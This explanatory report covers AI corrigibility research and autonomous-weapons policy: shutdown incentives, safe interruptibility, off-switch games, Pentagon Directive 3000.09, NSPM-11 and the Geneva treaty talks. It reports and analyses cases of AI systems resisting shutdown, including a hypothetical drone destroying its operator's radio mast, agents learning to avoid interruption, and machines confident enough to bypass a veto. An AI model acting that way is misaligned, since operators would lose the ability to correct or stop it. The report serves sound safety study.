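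A reward for shutting down has to be neither too low nor too high. Suppose a mission is worth 10 points to a drone, the operator has a 50% chance of aborting it, and the drone gets c points for obeying an abort order. On average it gets 5 + 0.5 × c. If it could give up 1 point to make an abort impossible, it would get 9, which is better when c is below 8. If it could give up 1 point to guarantee an abort, it would get c − 1, which is better when c is above 12. Between 8 and 12, it has no reason to influence the operator. The fewer points it has to give up to influence the operator, the narrower this range becomes, and if it gives up none, only c = 10 works.

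A refinement of Armstrong's method keeps the reward at the right level as circumstances change. If someone presses the shutdown button, the machine gets its score for shutting down plus a correction:

correction = expected score if nobody presses the button − expected score from shutting down

The machine's expected score is then the same whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it will shut down when told to and won't give up any of its ordinary score to change the chance of a shutdown.

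But they also prove that it won't give up any of that score to keep its shutdown mechanism working, however much harm a failure would do. In their example, a machine that writes the software for a fleet of construction vehicles doesn't make them stop on command, because that would take a little extra effort. A drone that coordinated a swarm might likewise not pass on a recall order.

The correction can also reward a machine for causing its own shutdown. Suppose a machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But if it builds an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected score "if nobody presses the button" is then 10, so the correction gives the machine 10 points on tails as well. A weapon with this correction could gain by provoking its operators,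 perhaps through dangerous behavior, into aborting any mission that was going badly.

Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a satisfactory solution, and they suspected that no simple combination of an ordinary objective and a shutdown objective would work.

### Training that ignores interruptions

A machine can learn from experience to avoid a veto, even if it doesn't plan ahead. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for working outside to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody intends to teach it this, but the interruptions become part of the task it is learning.

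Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour, and then making sure that the robot's estimates of what its actions are worth ignore the override. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Suppose that in a certain position, a drone gets 1 point for firing, but the operator forces it to hold fire 30% of the time. Two standard methods value the position differently:

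- Q-learning uses the best action available in the position, so it arrives at a value of 1.
- Sarsa uses the action the drone actually takes, including forced ones, so it arrives at 0.7.

A drone trained with Sarsa could therefore learn to prefer positions where the operator overrides it less often, such as behind a hill that blocks the radio. A drone trained with Q-learning would not learn this preference. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes Sarsa by making it learn from the action the drone would have chosen without the interruption.

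They leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly are as easy to fix. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, includes one in which a program has a 50% chance of being interrupted on its way to a goal but can disable the interruption by stepping on a button. The paper lists policy gradient, a common method that adjusts a policy directly, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

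The proofs also require the interruption to fail sometimes while the program learns, because the program has to keep exploring. This would be unacceptable in a live weapon. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the chance of failure after t steps is c / log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the interruption would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. Designers could accept this in a simulator, or choose a much smaller constant.

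Safe interruptibility has the same weakness as compensation. The program learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working.

### A veto as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies how to give a machine a positive reason to accept a veto. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

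Suppose an attack is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3, for instance because the target might be friendly. Acting at once yields

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1

If the operator can tell which case it is, they will approve the good attacks and veto the bad ones. Deferring then yields

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The machine does better by waiting, because a veto gives it new information about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the person chooses rationally and the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

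Now suppose the machine is certain that every kill is worth +1, while the operator still approves only 70% of attacks. Its expected score per target is 1 if it acts and 0.7 if it defers. Over ten targets, that is 10 points against 7, as in Hamilton's story. Under this objective, every veto is a mistake that loses a point. An explicit, certain objective therefore removes the incentive to accept a veto. Many kill objectives are of this kind, because they give each kill a fixed score that the operator cannot change.

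The same calculation shows that the drone has less reason to defer to its operator as it becomes more confident, even if it isn't completely certain. Suppose the operator is wrong equally often whether the attack is good or bad.

| Machine's confidence that the attack is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect operator | Deferring pays if the operator's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
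| 70% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 46% |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | Never pays |

At 99% confidence, the machine would bypass an operator who was wrong one time in 20. This may be reasonable if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But the calculation uses the machine's own estimate, and a classifier can be confident and wrong. Designers can't solve this problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no information about what people want is of little use.

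Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty doesn't help if the designers are wrong about how the machine should resolve it. They imagine a machine that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is uncertain what satisfies them. It might test whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines machines whose reward functions may be faulty and shows cases where they avoid shutdown. For example, a drone might be uncertain whether a target is a missile site or a decoy, while none of the objectives it considers gives any weight to a hospital next door. None of those objectives could then explain a veto meant to protect the hospital.

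Another difficulty arises when the machine knows things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

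| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore does better by sometimes bypassing a perfectly rational user, even though both want the same outcome. A drone with a better view of the target than its operator could be in a similar position.

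Sharing information can solve this. If the operator knows everything the machine knows, the machine loses nothing by always deferring. But sharing only some information can backfire. Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the operator more information makes the machine defer less. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts their game and argues that a small set of separate utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility in the adapted version. Its model explicitly tests whether the off switch still works, because compensation alone gives a machine no incentive to keep it working.

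### What rebellion requires

A weapon can act on an incentive to escape a veto only if it has some model of its operator or the link between them, actions that can affect either, and planning or training that covers those actions. Clark argues that a veto is a disadvantage to a capable machine with a settled goal, but that it creates an incentive only if the machine has some worthwhile way to weaken it. Soares and colleagues likewise say that it is easy to make simple machines shut down on command, and that problems begin when a machine can consider options such as disabling its shutdown code.

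The weapons described so far mostly lack at least two of these.

| Weapon | Model of the operator | Actions that could reach the operator or link | Planning or training that covers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | None | Can hit the vessel that fired it | None |
| Patriot | None known, though it receives orders | Few, since it engages objects in the air | None known |
| Harpy | None | Can dive at a friendly radar | None |
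| Kargu-2 | Recognises people, but not known to recognise its operator | Can fly at its operator | None known |
| GARC drone boat | None known beyond its lock and operating mode | Can ram people nearby | None known |
| Arkin's governor | Has an override signal, but doesn't predict its use | None, since it can only permit or block attacks | None |
| Lockheed's simulated fighter pilot | None in its published reward | None, since the simulator contained only two aircraft | Long training, but with no operator in it |
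| Language-model agent in the kill chain | Can reason about people and their rules | Can choose what the operator sees | Can plan such actions, but no public trials |

The trained fighter-pilot program could become more like Hamilton's drone if its designers added an operator, a radio mast and a veto over rewarded kills to the simulator. The program would still have to try attacking the mast during training, which might be rare at first because no reward would guide it towards doing so. If it happened by chance once in 100,000 simulated missions, a training run of ten million missions would include about 100 such attacks, each followed by a higher score.

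Designers could train the program with a score that gives it nothing to gain from cutting off the operator's orders, then test it in a simulator that includes the operator and the mast. This would be safer than leaving both out of the simulator. A program trained without them would never learn to attack them, but it would not learn to avoid them either, and the designers would not find out how it behaved with a real operator. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who studies military AI at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that her first reaction to Hamilton's story was "this is why we test in a simulation".

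Language-model agents, by contrast, have already learned about operators, radio masts and vetoes from text, so such an agent could consider attacking the mast even if the weapon's own training never included such an attack. Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that some AI agents had interfered with attempts to shut them down, but Clark considers it an open question whether the most advanced current systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

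## The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who rejected Colonel Hamilton's story, expected the Pentagon's review process to catch a drone like the one Hamilton described. The main rules for reviewing such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive is the department's own policy, so the department can change it without congressional approval.

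Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 version of the Pentagon's rules, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The rules require every weapon they cover to have certain failsafes, and some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials.

### Failsafes for every weapon

The Department of Defense requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. Suppose a commander gives a drone 40 minutes to find and attack a missile launcher in an area 10 kilometres square. If the drone finds one after 38 minutes but needs five more to reach it, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The directive doesn't require every weapon to carry a radio, and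 a drone without one can only break off. The 2012 version limited the time of an engagement but not the area.

Weapons also need anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or an intruder could cause. A drone with a small warhead could therefore have weaker protection than a cruise missile. Weapons that use AI must also withstand spoofing.

The controls must show trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform itself. They must also give clear feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The status requirement addresses the kind of mistake behind the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown. But a clear procedure for switching a weapon off is of little use if jamming blocks the order.

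Most of these requirements depend on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", which the directive doesn't quantify. Its main requirement is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version lacked the later statement that minimising failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets", so an official could have read that version as a reason to reject any weapon that might still fail. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the new directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security concerns these weapons raise.

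The directive excludes unarmed vehicles, so it probably didn't cover the drone boats that failed off California in 2025. It has presumably covered the GARC since the Navy armed one in 2026.

### Testing again after every change

A software update can make a weapon unsafe even after it has passed its tests. The directive therefore requires new tests after a change, to confirm that the update hasn't weakened any critical safety feature. These tests must also identify any new "operating state" and any change in how the weapon moves between states.

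The lost-link logic described earlier for a drone boat has four states, which allow 12 possible moves between states. If an engineer adds a fifth state for a boat under tow, testers have eight new moves to check, for a total of 20. Some may be dangerous. For example, a move from "tow" straight to "timeout" would send the boat to its recovery point while it was still attached to the tow rope.

The 2012 version required tests of every new operating state of a weapon. Under the 2023 version, the Pentagon's director of operational testing decides when to require them. The director may soon have fewer people to do this work. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two thirds.

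Counting states works badly for a learned policy because retraining a neural network can change its behaviour everywhere without adding a state. Testers instead have to run the weapon many times and count its mistakes. To be 95% confident that fewer than one engagement in r is unintended, they need about 3 × r trials in a row without a mistake, or 3,000 trials for one in 1,000. At 20 trials a day this takes 150 days, and in principle testers have to start again after each retraining.

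Simulation is much faster, and the directive recommends it where feasible, but a simulator can leave out the conditions that cause failures in the field. The directive also calls for AI weapons to be easy to reprogram, so that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. An engineer might retrain a classifier overnight and then need months to show that the new one is safer. A run-time monitor reduced this delay for the X-62A's engineers, but it can't check the choice of targets.

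### One weapon through the flow chart

Suppose the Army wants a drone that patrols a box 20 kilometres square, finds mobile missile launchers with a camera and a trained classifier, and attacks them without asking anyone. The directive includes a flow chart with four questions:

1. Does an earlier approval already cover the weapon, or will the Army use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? No, because it is new and selects its own targets.
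2. Does it defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, striking only objects and under an operator's supervision? No, because it goes looking for launchers.
3. Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels in a similar way? No.
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer does? No, because it carries a warhead.

A single yes would have sent the drone through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing rules. Four noes mean that it needs two senior reviews.

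The first comes before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. They also check that the drone's targeting logic and the Army's plan for using the drone account for risks to "non-targets", which would include a friendly launcher inside the box.

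The second review comes before the Army fields the drone, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research as a reviewer. The Army now has to show how the drone performed in realistic tests, including against an enemy trying to fool it, and that its operators are adequately trained. The Army must also have a way to detect when the surroundings or the incoming data have changed enough to cause failures.

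Small changes to the drone or its job can change the answer:

| Version of the drone | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| An operator selects every launcher, and the drone has no other mode | No, it is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with an autonomous mode for occasional use | Yes |
| It protects a base from incoming drones under supervision | No |
| It protects an uncrewed boat from incoming drones under supervision | No, under an exemption added in 2023 |
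| After approval, new software adds supply trucks to its targets | Yes, if the change is "substantial" enough to fall outside the approval |
| It hunts soldiers instead of launchers | Yes, but the directive doesn't forbid it |

The exemption for defending bases would cover a weapon like Patriot, even though Patriots have killed people on their own side while under human supervision. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements on design, testing and training, but the three senior officials don't check that they do.

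The branch developing a weapon is the first to judge which category it belongs to. It can ask a Pentagon working group for advice, and the department's purchasing rules are supposed to make it record why a weapon is exempt. A branch in a hurry still has a reason to describe its weapon as semi-autonomous, or an update as minor.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2023 version of the directive removed the 2012 version's ban on waiving the legal review. This may make little practical difference, because the directive separately requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of their weapons. The Institute for Law & AI lists an autonomous weapons waiver policy among the notable provisions of the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

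The public can't judge how well the senior review works. Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, published before the 2023 update, that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. After the update, a spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon. A lack of reviews might mean that nobody proposed a weapon that needed one, that designers kept an operator in charge to avoid it, or that the branches used the exemptions generously.

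### What happens when the link fails

In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to make sure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

If a pilot marks a truck and the link fails when the drone is 300 metres away, this rule allows the drone to continue towards that truck. If the truck disappears under trees, the drone may not pick another one. The rule therefore allows the terminal guidance common in Ukraine, but not a drone that searches for its own targets once it is jammed.

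The 2023 version does not appear to repeat this rule, but part of its effect remains. If designers deliberately let a drone select targets after it loses its link, the drone has an autonomous mode and needs senior review. The 2012 version had much the same result, because a weapon that broke the lost-link rule lost its exemption from that review.

The two versions differ more when the behaviour is accidental. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its users intend, so a drone still counts as one if its tracker slips from the marked truck to another. The 2012 rule required designers to prevent this specific failure. The 2023 version requires them only to reduce failures in general to acceptable levels, though it counts "communications degradation" among the causes of failure. A general duty can cover more situations, but a specific rule is easier to test, because an engineer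 can cut the communications link 100 times and see what the drone does.

The 2012 rule also prohibited a setting that let semi-autonomous weapons proceed when they received no message from their operators. That setting gave Hamilton's imaginary drone a reason to destroy the radio mast.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Previously, the Pentagon had to reissue, update or cancel its directives only every ten years. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy on AI could be out of date within six months.

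As of early December 2026, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, which may contain some of the new rules.

The memorandum calls on the government to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, controllable and steerable, and defines each term. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Steerability means being able to shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues the goals people set for it.

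An operator's veto contributes to controllability, because it lets a person stop a weapon that is doing the wrong thing. Steerability is whether designers can make the weapon pursue the right objective. Harpy is easy to steer because engineers can delete a radar from its library. A learned policy is harder to steer, as Lockheed found with its altitude penalty. The 2023 directive deals mostly with controllability. If the update adopts the new definitions, designers might have to show that training gave a weapon the intended objective, but the memorandum sets no standard for showing this.

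It does order the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to develop common testing methods within 120 days. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a law firm's summary, the methods go to the White House for review before publication "where appropriate".

Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he didn't see the memorandum as "a dramatic break" and approved of its passages on testing and control. Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't especially worried about the update either, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable for weapons that might kill their own crews, but a commander may accept more risk to civilians, or to allies far from the front.

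Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, was more worried. Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June that an update weakening safeguards and disrupting reviews "risks friendly fire and civilian harm incidents". He asked how the new directive would protect US troops from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and from targeting recommendations produced by AI.

Gallego also described how an enemy could benefit from such an accident. If an American weapon killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, the ally might close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy would then have a reason to cause the accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Investigators might mistake this misdirection for an ordinary error, especially if the spoofing left no trace in the weapon's records. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this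 danger and requested answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he hadn't heard back.

An unnamed defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". That claim goes further than the 2023 text, which requires human judgment over the use of force but also provides a way to approve autonomous weapons. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target has exercised judgment, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon strikes it.

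### What Congress wanted to add

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Liang, the framework would write the existing review process into law and specify what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack. Weapons would need a failsafe that returns them to manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

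The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This requirement could be one of the more useful ones, because people often fail to record near misses. If crews had reported Patriot's close calls in 1991, the Army would have had some measure of the danger before 2003.

The framework would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban autonomous weapons in general, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Individual senators also introduced bills, including Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set design and safety requirements. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) concluded in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the proposals left important gaps in the protection of civilians.

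The House version gave the Pentagon more freedom over autonomous weapons. But it would also extend the directive to AI that helps to plan operations, develop targets or recommend attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, called this a "big change". The 2023 directive applies to weapons, so it doesn't cover software that only gives a person a list of targets, even if the person approves everything on the list. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly proposes treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The rules would then cover the agents in the kill chain that Davidovic worries about.

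The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed on 8 December. Its announcement doesn't list which provisions survived.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, which would put it on the same level as the commands that run American wars. Each armed service is to set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

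*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the schedule, which Vincent obtained. The memo, dated 30 November, calls for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included permission for one in its version of the defence bill. The memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

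The command's stated mission is to build uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply and keep them supplied. Hegseth also wants it to have some of the powers of an armed service, which could include developing and buying weapons. The command might then submit a weapon for senior review and later use it in combat. Putting this work under one command could help safety if its headquarters learned from every accident. In 2025, rival boat makers began to share safety lessons only after a man was thrown into the water. Having one command could also weaken safety, because an organisation that has to deliver weapons quickly would decide which ones to describe as semi-autonomous. The directive would still require realistic tests, but the office that oversees them may have much less money.

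### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's January AI strategy led to a dispute over whether a supplier could impose its own failsafe. According to Liang, on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

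Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that the most advanced AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using them would endanger American troops as well as civilians. But he accepted that the United States might need such weapons one day, and said Anthropic had offered to help with research to make them more reliable. The company didn't object to military work in general, and NOTUS cites reports that the military used Claude to help plan attacks on Iran.

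The Pentagon answered that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, and that it would not let a company set the terms for operational decisions. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS in June likewise said that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

The contract clause would have made little difference if the Pentagon had no plans for such weapons, but it was stricter than the Pentagon's own rules. Directive 3000.09 permits a fully autonomous weapon once the right officials have approved it, and no US law specifically bans such weapons. "Any lawful use" would therefore have left the main restriction as the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic's argument about reliability, however, concerns the models of early 2026. It would need new evidence as models improve, and a limit based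 on reliability should include some test that a better model could pass.

The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions "unprecedented". Anthropic sued in two courts in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. Neither ruling settled whether the designations were legal.

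The government also argued in court that Anthropic might disable its model or change the model's behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone was crossing its limits. Anthropic replied that it could do neither once the model was running on the military's systems.

### A supplier's off switch

NSPM-11 addresses this fear without naming a company. It requires the government to make sure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends, disable or degrade it, or materially change it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether the quoted condition applies to all of these actions or only to changes. If it applies only to changes, a supplier couldn't keep an off switch even with the government's approval.

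The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. An agency can make an exception for up to a year if national security requires it.

A supplier can restrict its model in several ways. A contract can forbid certain uses, but the model will still work if the customer breaks the contract. Training can make the model refuse certain requests, even on a computer with no outside connection. A remote switch lets the supplier stop the model after delivery. The memorandum clearly prohibits a remote switch that works without approval. It might also prohibit trained refusals, since these can "prevent use", but a military model presumably has to refuse some orders, such as those from an intruder.

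As a failsafe, a remote switch has an advantage over an operator's veto because the supplier could stop every copy of a faulty model at once, while the operator can stop only one attack. The supplier may also be the first to learn of a fault, for example from a civilian customer, and it isn't under the same pressure as a commander to complete the mission.

But the supplier knows much less about the battle. It can't see whether a weapon is about to hit a school or stop a missile, particularly if the system runs on a classified network. An enemy who stole the supplier's credentials could disable a whole fleet, which is worse than extracting a key from one captured drone. An employee could also make a mistake, or the company could threaten a shutdown in a dispute over money.

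A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let f be the yearly chance of a dangerous fault, s the chance that the supplier stops it before anyone else does, and H the number of deaths this prevents. Let m be the yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown in combat, and D the deaths that would cause. The switch saves lives if

f × s × H > m × D

Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of a fault that would kill 50 people, and that the supplier would stop it 40% of the time. The switch then saves one life a year on average. If there is also a 1% chance each year of a wrongful shutdown that would kill 200 people, the switch causes an average of two deaths a year, and the military is better off without it. If crews could fall back on manual control, so that a shutdown killed only 50, that average would drop to half a death a year and the switch would be worth having. These numbers are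 invented, and nobody has published real ones, but the example shows that the safe state matters as much as the supplier's trustworthiness. An attack drone that stops selecting targets is usually harmless, but a missile defence that stops may leave a base unprotected.

Some of the benefits would remain if the government controlled the switch instead of the supplier. Contracts could require the supplier to report a dangerous fault within hours, and an officer who knows what the weapons are doing could then decide whether to stop them. This arrangement fits the memorandum and removes most of the danger from credentials stolen from the company. However, nobody outside the chain of command could stop a weapon whose users want to keep using it. Arkin's design had a similar gap, because its governor could report an override to outsiders but they couldn't reverse it.

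Removing the switch still leaves the military dependent on suppliers. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States relies on technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". A supplier with no remote access can still decline to renew its contract. The military might be able to keep running the model, but it would have to find and fix its faults without the people who trained it.

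## The Geneva talks, 2013 to 2026

The Pentagon's directive binds only the Pentagon. Governments have turned to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states meet in Geneva, for rules that would also apply to other armed forces. The member states took up autonomous weapons in 2013. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years writing an international instrument on these weapons, but left open whether it will be legally binding.

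### A treaty in which every member has a veto

*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the convention as a framework with five protocols, each covering one category of weapon. A protocol binds only the countries that join it. By May 2026, 111 countries had joined the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents.

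Members decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal. This helps keep the countries that build autonomous weapons at the table, because nobody can outvote them. It also limits the text to what the most reluctant country will accept, and deleting a disputed paragraph is often the quickest way to reach agreement. Belgium warned against such deletions in March 2026 (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

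The main steps so far, the earlier ones from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, were:

- In 2013, members asked for an informal meeting of experts, and held three between 2014 and 2016.
- In 2016, they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.
- In 2019, they adopted a list of guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons.
- In 2023, the group reported that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of such weapons' operations. Members then gave it three years to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".
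- On 4 September 2026, the group adopted those elements by consensus.

The phrase about not prejudging the instrument's nature let countries that wanted a treaty and countries that opposed one work on the same text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiating from that text grew from 42 countries in September 2025, when Brazil spoke on their behalf, to more than 70 a year later.

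### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

The GGE on LAWS rolling text, the expert group's draft of December 2025, would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and set conditions for using the others. The prohibition would cover the use of weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise can't comply with the laws of war. States would also refrain from making, buying or transferring such weapons, apart from a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures.

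On its own, this ban changes little, because using such a weapon is already illegal. A more substantial provision prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This could rule out using a weapon controlled by a learned policy in surroundings very different from those it was trained in, even if the same weapon would be lawful elsewhere.

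The ICRC wanted to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons outright. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that this ban had wide support but did not reach the final text, and that the group had merely restated general principles where it could not agree on specific prohibitions.

In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and for a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a farmhouse is a military objective only while fighters are using it, and camera images may not show whether they are. Under these rules an army could still use Harpy against radars, but it could not let a Kargu-2 choose human targets.

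It is also clearer than before which weapons the text covers. The adopted text excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞. At the closing session, the group's chair added that a "specific group of targets" means one those people have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the weapon chooses among its members, the text applies, according to a United Nations transcript. This distinction closely follows the Pentagon's and also leaves unsettled what happens when a formation scatters before the drones arrive.

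### Failsafes in the draft

The December 2025 draft contains several measures that work as failsafes:

| Measure | What it could prevent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | A weapon that strays or keeps repeating a mistake | A mistake within the limits |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person, including through real-time learning | A weapon that widens its own list of targets | Bad behaviour learned before the mission |
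| Timely deactivation, self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | A lost weapon that stays dangerous | An attack that happens before anyone can intervene |
| A defined perimeter and only military objects as targets | Attacks on homes and civilian cars | Attacks on friendly military vehicles |
| Understandable interfaces, instructions and training | A crew that loses track of a weapon's mode | A crew with no independent evidence about a target |

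The limit on the number of engagements is new compared with the Pentagon's directive, which limits time and area. Suppose each engagement has an independent 5% chance of hitting a friendly vehicle, and the weapon must stop and ask a person after N engagements. The chance that it has hit at least one friend by then is

1 − 0.95^N

which is 5% for one engagement, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. The limit doesn't make the weapon more accurate, but it gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. It is more valuable when mistakes are not independent. A classifier that mistakes one truck in a friendly convoy for an enemy will probably make the same mistake about the next, and a limit of five would save the rest of the convoy.

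The deactivation measure does not guarantee the operator a veto after launch. The draft joins deactivation and self-destruction with "and/or", so a drone with no radio link could satisfy it with a self-destruct timer. The version adopted in September asks for the ability to stop or disable a weapon only as far as feasible, according to 日本時事新聞.

The December wording used "should" for all these measures but made the prohibitions mandatory. If states adopted that wording unchanged as a protocol, the bans would be binding but the failsafes would only be recommended.

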